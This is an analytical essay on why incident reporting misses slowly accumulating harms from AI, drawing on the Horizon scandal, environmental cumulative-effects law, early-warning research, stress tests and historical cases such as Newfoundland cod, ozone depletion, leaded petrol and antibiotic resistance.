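An agency that receives every complaint may not have time to read any of them properly, which is a good reason to set some minimum severity for reports. Wei and Heim (2025) make this point in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, after reviewing how nine American industries report incidents. But they also cite a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, so keeping only the major ones would discard more than 99% of the reports.

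Companies can also exploit the exact wording of a floor. Some US states did not require companies to tell customers about stolen data if the data was encrypted, so companies stayed silent even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. According to Wei and Heim, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

Lowering the floor achieves little if officials close each record without keeping a running total. Suppose the AI system in the benefits office misreads one common type of payslip. A family appeals, and an official corrects the decision and closes the case. The next family's appeal goes to another official. Every appeal succeeds, and the office might win praise for correcting mistakes quickly, but the system keeps misreading payslips and the families who never appeal keep losing money.

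Editors of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, have struggled to record repeated harms. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) describe the difficulties of recording more than 750 incidents. A popular system can harm thousands of people in nearly the same way, and reports often lack the details needed to tell one case from another. The editors have proposed listing such cases as "variants" of a known incident.

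People who classify incidents also find it hard to decide where an incident begins and ends. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government eventually resigned. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use or when the harm stopped, and each family's case could count as a separate incident. The database has one entry for the whole scandal and one for Facebook's offensive translation of a text about the Thai king's birthday ceremony, so counting entries would give the two equal weight.

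### Losses with no event or no culprit

Some losses never produce an event to report. A trainee who lets AI assess every claim may never learn to assess one, but this doesn't happen on any particular day. Nobody complains, and the software works as intended. California's reports must include the incident's date, which nobody could supply, and the European definition requires an "incident or malfunctioning".

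The loss might eventually contribute to a reportable incident. Suppose a patient dies ten years later because no doctor on duty could recognise an AI system's mistake. The hospital would report the death, but it would probably attribute it to a software error and recommend a software fix. It might not mention that doctors used to catch such errors.

Paeth and colleagues say that harms spread across a whole society are among the most pressing and most difficult to identify. In one example, YouTube allegedly recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the election. It's unclear whether this directly harmed any individual viewer, though it may have harmed public debate. The database's editors record such cases but find them the hardest to analyse and compare with others. One of the main schemes researchers use to classify the incidents is based on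 technical causes of failure, so it is a poor fit for harm from a system that worked.

In other cases, many events occur, but too many contributors are involved for anyone to assign blame. Suppose judges stop trusting video after seeing 5,000 forgeries, 100 from each of 50 companies' tools. Without any one of those companies, judges would have seen 4,900 forgeries and probably still stopped trusting video. This fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for a structural cause, because changing one company's behaviour would leave the risk about the same.

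Reporting rules that depend on causation are bad at catching harm that builds up from many sources. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider must report a serious incident once it has established that its system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have caused it. If the same rule covered video generators, a company might have to report a forgery that ruined someone's custody case, but no company would have to report that judges had stopped trusting video, because none would have caused that alone.

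Article 73 does recognise larger-scale harm in one respect. It sets a two-day reporting deadline for a "widespread infringement", which is roughly illegal conduct that harms people in several EU countries. But most of what weakens skills or oversight is legal, so this deadline doesn't cover it.

### Reports without a count of uses

Suppose a database lists 100 harmful mistakes by AI hiring systems one year and 200 the next. If employers used the systems for 1 million decisions in the first year and 4 million in the second, the rate of reported mistakes halved, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. If the number of decisions stayed the same, the rate doubled. The count may also have risen partly because journalists looked harder for mistakes.

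Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that the missing count of how often AI is used is the field's most important unsolved measurement problem. An estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences. Nobody counts the deepfakes people make, either. Self-driving cars are the main exception, because American regulators can compare crashes with miles driven.

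Even a hospital with perfect records would have to choose what to measure AI injuries against. Santoro suggests three possibilities: outputs from an AI system, recommendations that a doctor responds to, or patient visits during which AI is active. Suppose a hospital links 50 injuries to AI in a year with 5 million outputs, 200,000 recommendations and 20,000 visits. The rate is 1 per 100,000 outputs, 1 per 4,000 recommendations or 1 per 400 visits. All three are correct, and a company selling the software would presumably advertise the lowest.

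However, a rate alone would not show a build-up, and it could hide one. In the hiring example with 4 million decisions, the rate of reported mistakes halves while their number doubles, and damage accumulates with the number. A system becoming safer per use is therefore no reason to relax if people are using it far more.

A count of uses is more helpful for estimating harm that nobody reports. Suppose a careful test finds that the hiring systems get 1 decision in 200 wrong. Over 4 million decisions, that is about 20,000 mistakes. If the database lists 200, it contains 1% of them.

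### The Post Office Horizon scandal

Britain's Horizon scandal shows how long a pattern can stay hidden when institutions handle each case separately. Horizon was accounting software, not AI. The government-owned Post Office began installing it in branches in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for money missing from their accounts.

Faults in Horizon made money appear to be missing when it was not. Many subpostmasters paid the difference from their own savings, which left no criminal case to count. Courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases involving Horizon evidence. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

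Many subpostmasters later recalled that Post Office helpline staff had told them nobody else was having such problems. Courts in England also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The best evidence of a fault was that other branches were having the same problems, and a single defendant had little means of finding that out.

Suppose a company has 10,000 branches, each with one manager, and 1 manager in 1,000 steals each year. The company should expect about 10 thefts a year, and a year with more than 20 should come less than once in 500 years. If it looks at a single branch where money is missing, it can reasonably suspect theft, but if it looks at all the branches together and finds money missing from 60 in one year, it should suspect its accounting software.

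People outside the Post Office exposed the pattern by bringing the cases together. In 2009 the magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters, and Alan Bates, who had lost his branch, helped found a campaign group. Bates and more than 500 others later sued the Post Office together. The lawsuit forced the disclosure of a log of known errors kept by Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so many times.

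Even then, the courts kept overturning convictions individually or in small groups. Some of those convicted had died by the time Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions at once in May 2024, a few months after a television drama about Bates had caused a public outcry.

Case-by-case handling was only part of the problem, because people at Fujitsu and the Post Office knew about some of the bugs in Horizon. In 2013 the Post Office started a weekly call to collect all Horizon problems in one place. Within weeks, one of its outside lawyers warned in writing that someone had reportedly ordered the destruction of the call's minutes. An organisation that would have to pay if a pattern were found has a strong reason not to look for one, so it should not be the only holder of the records.

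The pattern of harm from Horizon was also easier to find than some patterns of AI harm would be. One program caused the false shortfalls, and one company kept a log of the program's faults. Lost trust in video would have thousands of causes, and no such log of them exists.

### What pooled reports can do

Incident reports are still worth collecting despite these problems. A report takes little effort to produce, and it usually describes a particular system that somebody can fix. Estimates of lost trust or skill take much longer, and it is often unclear who should act on them. The mistake is to grade each event alone and never consider it alongside others. CSET's own study avoided this by grouping separate incidents to identify six general ways in which AI leads to harm.

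Aviation has the best-known system for pooling reports. Since the 1970s, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have reported safety problems, including mistakes that hurt nobody, to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system and removes names from the reports. With some exceptions, the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, can't use them to punish anyone. When one pilot misreads a confusing chart, it looks like carelessness, but pooled reports can show that forty pilots misread the same chart and that it should be redrawn.

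The system has received more than 2 million reports, and Wei and Heim say it has revealed hazards that other sources did not. Some aviation reporting is also nearly complete. One study they cite estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported to the Federal Aviation Administration. With that coverage and good records of the number of flights, an analyst can tell whether such collisions are actually becoming more common.

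It might be hard to do the same for AI. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined an American scheme modelled on the aviation one and also run by NASA. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would cooperate readily, because the developers compete fiercely and already withhold information about their models. General-purpose AI also causes harm in many industries, so the reports would start out scattered. In a European poll, consumers with a faulty product told the shop or service provider 81% of the time but a government agency only 10%.

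Wei and Heim describe seven choices that designers of a reporting system have to make. The last column below applies each choice to harm that accumulates.

| Design choice | Main options | What would help to reveal a build-up |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or holding people accountable | Learning, because people admit small mistakes more readily when they don't expect punishment |
| Who sends and receives reports | Users, victims, companies, employees, outside groups, governments | Many kinds of sender, and a recipient with no stake in the result |
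| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | All three, with links between related cases |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazards, exposure to a hazard, near misses or actual harm | Near misses as well as harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory reports of severe events and voluntary reports of small ones |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, so that investigators can still ask questions and spot duplicates |
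| What happens afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audits or regulatory action | Sharing, so that someone can combine the reports |

A designer could make all these choices well and still grade every report separately. Combining reports would be part of the last stage, and Wei and Heim think the process of learning from reports is still immature for AI. Combining reports also can't reveal harm that nobody reported, such as trainees never learning a skill, so the total harm has to be measured directly.

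Regulators want to find patterns across incidents, but they will pool only events that have already passed the legal threshold. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports as an early warning system that should help authorities identify "potentially harmful patterns". From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report that combines the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. That report could be almost empty even in a year with thousands of small harms.

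## What would detect the build-up?

Incident reports can't show how much damage remains, so someone has to measure the damage, or the capacity to repair it, directly. Assessors can add up the effects of many small decisions. Analysts can time how long an institution takes to recover from minor setbacks, and managers can switch the AI off and see what their staff can still do.

### Adding up small effects

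Suppose a river carries 100 units of water in a dry summer, and its fish die if the flow drops below 60. Farms already take 34 units, and a town has applied to take 5. Another farm now asks for 2. An official would normally approve a request for 2% of the river by itself. But if the town and the new farm both get what they asked for, only 59 units remain and the fish die.

Environmental regulators try to detect this kind of build-up with *cumulative effects assessment*. The best-known version comes from the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the 1970 law that makes US federal agencies study the environmental effects of their decisions. In 1978 the president's Council on Environmental Quality issued binding rules that required agencies to add an action's impact to those of past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, including private ones. The rules' definition of cumulative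 impact, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), covered "individually minor but collectively significant" actions.

An assessor starts with what might be damaged, in this case the fish, and looks at the whole stretch of river they use, even if it crosses county lines. The baseline is the flow before anyone took water. The assessor then adds up existing uses, the town's application and the new request, and compares the total with the loss of flow the fish can tolerate.

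Each step can go wrong. An assessor who uses today's flow of 66 units as the baseline and overlooks the town sees a drop to 64, which looks harmless. The next assessor may then use 64 as the baseline. Often nobody knows the level at which the fish die, so assessors compare the total with an official target. Responsibility can also be split among many agencies. A US government review in 1994 found that more than 400 agencies might make decisions affecting a single mile of the San Francisco Bay delta.

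In practice, agencies often assessed cumulative effects badly or not at all. McCold and Holman (1995), in *Cumulative impacts in environmental assessments*, examined 89 short assessments from the first half of 1992. Only 35 mentioned cumulative effects, and nearly half of those gave no evidence for their conclusions. Agencies then wrote about 45,000 short assessments in a typical year and only 450 full ones, so projects that looked minor usually got the less rigorous review.

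A benefits office that wanted to assess a new AI system this way would face the same problems. It would have to count the AI tools it already used and those that neighbouring offices were about to buy, then estimate how many people the region needs who can decide a claim unaided, which nobody knows. NEPA also only requires agencies to consider effects, so an agency could correctly predict that the fish would die and still approve the farm.

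### The repeal of the American rule

The first Trump administration removed the definition of cumulative impacts from the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) rules in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order that had directed the Council on Environmental Quality to issue binding rules. The Council withdrew all of its NEPA rules that February and made the withdrawal final in January 2026. It explained in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) that without the order it had no power to bind other agencies. Some commenters objected to the Council's guidance that agencies should not consider cumulative effects.

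Meanwhile, the Supreme Court narrowed what NEPA itself requires. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided 8–0 in May 2025, concerned a proposed crude oil railway in Utah. The Court held that agencies need not analyse separate projects upstream or downstream, such as oil wells and refineries, and that judges should defer to agencies on how far their analysis should extend (Kranz and Perls, 2025, *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*).

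Lawyers disagree about what this means for cumulative effects. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) notes that the Court did not specifically address them. Paterson (2026), in *After Cumulative Effects*, argues that the ruling still weakens the analysis of these effects, because agencies can leave out those beyond their own authority. Paterson's worry seems justified, because if each official along the river considers only the water he or she controls, nobody calculates the total. Lower courts have also read the ruling broadly, and one appeals court wrote that "the era of searching NEPA review is over", according to ACOEL (2025), an association of environmental lawyers.

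In February 2026 the Interior Department dropped its own requirement to analyse cumulative impacts (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*). On 3 December Trump signed a broad permitting law (Geman, 2026, *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*). As introduced in September, the bill described NEPA as a procedure for considering "reasonably foreseeable" effects, without mandating a particular outcome (U.S. Senate, 2026, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*). American agencies can still choose to add up small effects, but the Council's rules no longer require it. California and the European Union require such assessments under their own laws.

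Supporters of the repeal mainly complained about delay and the Council's lack of authority, so the repeal is not evidence that the method fails. It does suggest that measurement that is slow and often produces unwelcome results is unlikely to last unless somebody is required to do it.

### Does recovery slow down before a threshold?

An assessor who adds up effects needs to know where the limit is. In the 2009 paper *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, Marten Scheffer and other ecologists proposed a warning sign that doesn't require knowing the limit. They argued that many systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a threshold.

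The imaginary benefits office whose errors spoil its files behaves this way. Suppose a one-off mistake spoils a few extra files. If the AI system normally spoils 50 files a year, each extra unit of damage leads staff to repair another 0.28 units a year, so most of the extra damage is gone within 1/0.28, or about 3.5 years. At 99 files a year, there are fewer sound files and each extra unit of damage adds only 0.04 units of repair a year, so the same recovery takes 25 years.

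| Files spoiled each year | Damage settles at | Largest sudden loss the office can survive | Time to repair about 63% of a small extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 71 | 3.5 years |
| 90 | 34 | 32 | 7.9 years |
| 99 | 45 | 10 | 25 years |

If n is the number of files spoiled each year, the recovery time in this model is:

recovery time = 25 / √(100 − n)

Between 90 and 99 files a year, the recovery time triples, so it is a much more sensitive signal than the visible damage. The safety margin, meaning the largest sudden loss the office can survive, is 250 divided by the recovery time. Nobody has such a formula for a real court or hospital, but steadily lengthening recovery times would still be a reason to worry.

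Analysts can look for signs of the build-up before there is an obvious shock. When recovery is slow, the effects of one year's bad luck last into the next, so each year's damage resembles the previous year's more closely. In the model, the correlation between one year's damage and the next year's rises from 0.75 at 50 files a year to 0.88 at 90 and 0.96 at 99. Random fluctuations in damage also get larger, because the effects of new bad luck add to those that haven't yet worn off.

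*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) provides some experimental evidence that warning signs can appear before an ecosystem finishes changing state. The researchers gradually added predatory fish to a small lake in Michigan to push its food web into a different state, and compared it with a nearby lake that they left alone. They saw warning signs more than a year before the change was complete.

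In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) object that researchers often look for warning signs in the records of systems already known to have collapsed. They simulated systems that were not getting closer to a threshold and picked out those that collapsed by chance. Many of these showed apparent warning signs, because a run of bad luck looks like slow recovery from a disturbance. Finding such signs before past collapses therefore doesn't show that the signs would have predicted those collapses.

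False alarms would be a serious problem even for a fairly good test. Suppose 50 of a country's 1,000 benefits offices are close to a threshold, and a test flags 80% of those and 20% of the rest. The test would produce 40 correct alarms and 190 false ones. A government that banned AI at every flagged office would be acting on a false alarm in most cases, but it could reasonably use the alarms to decide which offices to examine more closely.

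The data are an even bigger obstacle. With 30 years of yearly records at 50 files a year and another 30 years at 90, the office could not reliably tell a correlation of 0.75 from one of 0.88. Monthly measurements would help little, because analysts need to observe many recoveries and each one takes years. The records also have to be consistent. If the office changed its definition of a wrong file halfway through, the change could hide a real signal or create a false one. Most organisations have used generative AI for only a few years, and many have changed models several times in that period.

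Some thresholds give no such warning. In the office that could correct at most 80 decisions a year, small setbacks fade as fast at 79 errors a year as at 50. Slowing recovery can warn of damage that gradually weakens repair, but recovery may not slow as errors approach a fixed limit on staff capacity.

Tracking recovery from outages may be the most practical way to detect the build-up. When an AI service fails for a day, an organisation can record how long it takes to clear the backlog. If clearing it takes two days one year and six days three years later, with the same number of staff and claims, the organisation's ability to recover has probably declined.

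### Switching the AI off

A more direct test is to take the AI away and measure what people can still do. Electricity companies already test reserve capacity this way. North American reliability rules require them to check, at least once every three years, that the generators that would restart the grid after a total blackout can start without outside power.

A benefits office could have officials decide a random sample of claims without AI and compare their accuracy and speed with last year's. This requires no theory about thresholds, and one test can reveal a problem that decades of records might not. It measures the capacity for repair as well as the damage.

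The average score could hide the problem for years, though. Suppose eight experienced officials get 90% of claims right unaided and two recruits get 40%. The office scores 80%, which seems fine. If retirements later leave two experienced officials and eight recruits, it scores 50%. Managers who tested recruits separately would have noticed the problem while there were still eight experienced officials to teach them.

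Tests can also be too short or too easy. Staff who know the date can prepare, and people who cope for a day by working late might not cope for three months. Hospitals also face an ethical problem, because if AI improves care, switching it off for a test will leave some patients worse off. They can avoid much of this harm by testing doctors on old cases with known answers, such as recorded colonoscopies in which experts have marked every polyp. But a doctor watching a recording doesn't steer the camera, so this tests only part of the skill.

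### Testing a whole system

A country could be unprepared for an AI failure even if every hospital passes its own switch-off test. Suppose twelve hospitals each plan to cope by hiring the same 40 temporary doctors. Each plan works if only one hospital needs them, but if all twelve use the same AI provider and it fails, they will all need those doctors in the same week.

Financial regulators use *stress tests* to look for this kind of weakness. In 2009 the US authorities applied the same hypothetical recession to the 19 largest American bank holding companies and found that ten needed about $75 billion more capital between them. Using the same scenario for every bank reveals losses that would hit many of them at once. But most such tests calculate each bank's losses separately and largely leave out how banks would affect each other. In an exercise that ended in 2024, the Bank of England asked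 roughly 50 banks, insurers and funds how they would react to the same market shock, and found that some funds were counting on loans that the banks did not plan to make.

A stress test can miss weaknesses that its scenario doesn't expose. Ireland's two biggest banks passed a European stress test in July 2010, and in November the country needed an international bailout, largely because of its banks. In an equivalent test for AI, regulators might ask every hospital, court and benefits office what it would do if a major provider's models became unavailable, or turned out to have been making the same mistake for a year. Regulators would then have to check whether different institutions' plans relied on the same people.

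*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues at the University of Toronto and other institutions, calls for tests of how AI affects whole institutions. Developers mostly test one model's answers at a time, but a million individually harmless answers can overwhelm a government agency. The draft proposes filling a simulated institution with AI agents that play the public, then increasing the load until the institution stops working. One of its questions is how many AI-written submissions a public consultation can receive before officials can no longer find the useful ones.

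The Council on Environmental Quality received about 108,000 submissions when it consulted on repealing the NEPA rules. Roughly 90,000 were form letters, and only about 457 were unique comments. Officials can deal with identical letters together. If AI had made each of those 90,000 letters different, one person spending ten minutes on each would have needed more than seven years of full-time work to read them.

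Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that simulated people inherit the biases of the models used to generate them, so researchers would have to check the results against real institutions. They also want continuous monitoring and shared reports of near misses. Monitoring is essential because a simulation can estimate where an institution would fail but not how close it is to that point today.

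They also propose "Institutional Safety Levels", under which riskier uses of AI would trigger stronger safeguards. For example, a court that went from using AI for research memos to using it for bail recommendations would have to tell defendants, keep full records and have a person approve each decision. This would catch a sudden change in use, but not a slow decline in which the court keeps using AI for the same task while its staff get worse at checking the AI's work. The safeguards should therefore also depend on measured human performance.

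### What someone could measure now

Researchers could track trust in recordings by asking new participants each year to read about the same disputed accusation and showing half of them a genuine clip of what happened. Suppose 30% believe the accusation without the clip and 80% believe it with the clip. If five years later those figures were 30% and 60%, the clip would be adding 30 percentage points instead of 50. With 500 people in each half, a drop that large would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

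People should trust clips less if fakes become more common, so a drop in trust is not always damage. A third group could therefore see the clip along with a witness's account or a record of its chain of custody. If that restored belief to 80%, the ordinary ways of checking evidence would still be working. Nobody seems to run such an experiment regularly. The Reuters Institute's yearly *Digital News Report* asks people whether they worry about telling true from false online, but someone can worry a lot and still believe a particular clip.

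Skill is easier to measure because some professions already keep the necessary records. For example, Britain's National Endoscopy Database collects colonoscopy results from hospitals. If each record reliably noted whether AI was on, analysts could track thousands of doctors' detection rates without AI and compare recent trainees with earlier ones. Hospitals would have to keep doing enough colonoscopies without AI to make this possible. Even a profession that tests people regularly may not know whether their skills are declining. Airline pilots take regular simulator checks, yet in 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the aviation regulator was poorly placed to determine how often they flew by hand.

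Figures on how much people use AI are a poor substitute for testing oversight directly. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that people who let AI write all their code may not have lost control in any important sense. Like Mitchell and colleagues, it suggests planting cases that reviewers should flag and counting how many they miss. This would test whether reviewers have control in practice, whereas the RAND metrics mostly describe who has the formal power to decide.

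Twenty planted decisions a month are too few to judge the benefits office by a single month. If officials catch three of the 20, their true catch rate could be from 3% to 38%. If they catch 36 of 240 over a year, it is probably between 11% and 20%, which is precise enough to reveal a large decline. The office would also have to remove the planted decisions before any family received one.

For years, airports have used software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. Anthropic's test of dangerous commands used the same idea for AI, but it was a single experiment. No government appears to regularly publish how many AI mistakes its officials catch.

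One commenter on the disempowerment post objected that planted cases mostly test for the failures managers expect. Oversight can also fail after a reviewer spots the problem, because the organisation fears being sued or reacts slowly. Experienced officials from another office could invent some of the planted mistakes, which would make them less predictable. To find out whether anyone acts on a warning, the office could record how many days it takes a family to get its money after an official flags a real mistake.

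## Have small harms added up to lasting damage before?

AI is too new for its harms to have been measured over decades, but some older small harms have had that long to add up. A single fishing boat, spray can, car exhaust or prescription did very little damage, and most of the activity was legal. In each case it matters whether the damage lasted, whether it weakened the capacity for repair, when people noticed it and whether they reversed it.

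### Newfoundland cod

Northern cod live off Labrador and north-eastern Newfoundland in Canada. They once supported one of the world's largest fisheries, with a peak catch of 810,000 tonnes in 1968, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). Each boat took only a tiny share of that. Catches fell through the 1970s and recovered briefly in the 1980s before the stock collapsed.

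In the 1980s, people who fished from small boats near the shore complained that cod were getting scarcer and smaller. Government scientists were more optimistic, partly because they relied on the catch rates of offshore trawlers. Cod bunch together as their numbers fall, so the trawlers could still fill their nets from a shrinking stock. By 1989 the scientists realised that they had badly overestimated the stock, but the government did not close the fishery until July 1992. About 30,000 people lost their jobs, according to Goodlede's *As Northern cod stocks rebound, Newfoundlanders are expressing cautious optimism* (2026).

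The government expected the closure to last two years, but it lasted 32, although limited inshore fishing continued for most of that time. Stopping most of the fishing was not enough, because the rest of the food web had collapsed too. The sea was extremely cold in those years, and stocks of capelin, a small fish that cod eat, crashed in 1991. In the early 1990s, causes other than fishing were killing older cod at a rate that would wipe out more than 90% of them in a year. In 2025, the equivalent figure was about 23%, and fishing killed about 4%. Scientists still do not fully understand why so many cod died, so overfishing may be only part of the explanation.

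The total weight of mature cod hit its lowest point in 1995 and then rose unevenly. It has almost doubled since 2022, from 284,000 to 542,000 tonnes, and Fisheries and Oceans Canada now rates the stock as healthy, with 70% confidence. The government raised the 2026 catch limit from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes, as ECO Magazine's *Northern Cod Enters Healthy Zone for First Time Since 1992 Moratorium* reports. That is still less than a quarter of the 1988 limit.

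The official rating exaggerates the recovery somewhat. It compares the stock with the amount of cod that would support the largest sustainable catch, and scientists have revised that amount downwards. The department acknowledges that the stock's status has tended to improve more between assessments than the weight of fish alone would justify. A lower standard may be right if the sea now supports fewer cod, but also makes it easier to forget how many there used to be.

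The conservation group Oceans North (2026) wanted the government to wait until the stock had grown for longer before allowing more fishing. The group expects total removals to rise by about 55% from 2025. For a slightly smaller increase of 50%, the department estimates a 44% chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026, but only a 5% chance that it will be back in the "critical zone", where it is at risk of serious harm.

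One cod stock has recovered, but nearby stocks under the same government have not. Cod in the northern Gulf of St Lawrence have been in the critical zone since 1990 and were at 30% of the zone's upper limit in 2025, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026). Cod off Newfoundland's south coast have been in the critical zone since 2000, and Ardis (2026), in *South Coast Cod Stock Deep in Critical Zone*, reported in November that the future of their commercial fishery was still in question.

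The fish also recovered too late for many people in Newfoundland and Labrador. The province lost more than a tenth of its population between 1992 and 2007, as families left to find work elsewhere.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. A single can of spray harmed nobody nearby. But CFCs drift up to the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about this in 1974. Scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985 (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025, *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*).

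Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. At first it required richer countries only to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s, but governments later tightened it into a full phase-out. By November 2026, countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that supports the treaty.

The damage persists because CFCs can stay in the atmosphere for decades, but it does not weaken the ozone layer's ability to recover. Sunlight constantly makes new ozone, so the layer thickens as the chlorine declines. In the Antarctic ozone layer, levels of the harmful chemicals have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to their levels before the hole appeared. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's World Meteorological Organization, gives the 2022 international assessment's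 estimates of when ozone should return to its 1980 level: around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The ozone hole can still be large in a single year. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US agency that measures it with NASA, blamed unusually strong winds around Antarctica and said recovery was still on track for later this century. The hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

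A small exemption in the treaty has led to much larger leaks than governments expected. They did not restrict chemicals used as *feedstocks*, or raw materials for making other chemicals, because they assumed that only 0.5% would leak and that use would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstock use instead rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% now leaks. For every 100 tonnes used in 2000, of which negotiators would have expected half a tonne to leak, factories now use 263 tonnes and lose about 9.5 tonnes.

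In *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (2026), Reimann, Western and colleagues estimate that leakage at this rate would delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, to 2073. They calculated their dates differently from the 2022 assessment, so the two sets are not directly comparable, but seven years is a serious delay from a leak that governments had considered negligible.

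People can correct such problems as long as someone keeps measuring. In 2018 scientists reported that one banned chemical, CFC-11, was declining more slowly than it should. They traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. But the monitoring network is now shrinking (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026), and in November 2026 governments failed to agree on arrangements for new stations.

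### Leaded petrol

From the early 1920s, oil companies added a lead compound to petrol to improve engine performance. Several workers making the compound died of lead poisoning in 1924. American health officials investigated but found no good grounds for a ban, and for decades the industry funded most of the research on whether leaded petrol was safe. By the 1970s almost all the world's petrol contained lead, according to Petroleum Australia.

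Each car released a tiny amount of lead, and the harm to any one child was usually too small for a doctor to notice. Suppose lead lowers every child's IQ by three points in a country with a million children. Nobody could detect the loss from one child's test score, because healthy children's scores differ by far more than that. But if the average falls from 100 to 97 and the spread stays the same, the share of children scoring below 70, a threshold doctors often use in diagnosing intellectual disability, rises from 2.3% to 3.6%. That is 13,000 more children. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points.

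The United States began to cut lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet pollution rules. In 1986 Japan became the first country to fully ban leaded petrol, according to Our World in Data. The UN Environment Programme began a worldwide campaign in 2002, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, ran out in July 2021. The UN estimates that ending the use of leaded petrol prevents 1.2 million early deaths a year, according to DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021). Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

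Whether this counts as a reversal depends on the generation. The average level of lead in young American children's blood has fallen by more than 90% since the late 1970s, so later generations have largely escaped the harm. But the loss is mostly permanent for adults whose brains were damaged by lead in childhood, and lead from old exhaust is still in the soil beside many roads.

### Antibiotic resistance

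A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic for pneumonia is usually right to do so. The drug kills susceptible bacteria, but any resistant ones survive and multiply. Billions of prescriptions and heavy use on farms make resistant bacteria common. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about resistance as early as 1945, when few people had taken the drug.

The Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance project, an international team, published the most widely used estimates in *The Lancet* in 2024. In 2021, about 4.71 million people died with infections in which resistance played some part. About 1.14 million of them would have survived if the same bacteria had responded to drugs. The team forecasts that deaths of this second kind will reach 1.91 million a year by 2050 and total 39 million from 2025 to 2050. It estimates that better healthcare and wider access to antibiotics could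 prevent 92 million deaths over the same period, many of them among people who now get no suitable treatment.

Using less of an antibiotic doesn't reliably make it effective again. In Finland, doctors sharply cut their use of erythromycin and similar drugs in the early 1990s, and resistance in one common throat bacterium fell from 16.5% to 8.6% in four years. In Britain, prescriptions for another family of drugs, the sulphonamides, fell by about 98% during the 1990s, yet resistance in the gut bacterium *E. coli* rose from about 40% to 46%. One likely reason is that bacteria often carry resistance to several drugs together, so using one drug can preserve resistance to another.

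Of the four cases, antibiotic resistance most clearly weakens our ability to repair the damage. When an ordinary antibiotic fails, doctors turn to a reserve drug, and bacteria start to become resistant to that too. Companies could develop more antibiotics, but hospitals rightly use a new one as little as possible, so it earns little. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018 and went bankrupt the next year.

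### What made reversal possible?

| | Did the damage persist? | Did it weaken repair? | When did people notice? | Have they reversed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern cod | For about three decades | Yes, fewer cod were left to breed | 1980s | Largely for this stock, but not for some of its neighbours |
| Ozone layer | For decades | No | 1974 in theory, 1985 in the Antarctic | Under way, with full recovery expected around 2066 |
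| Leaded petrol | For life in many people, and for decades in soil | Only slightly | 1920s for factory workers, 1970s for the public | Yes for new generations, no for many people already harmed |
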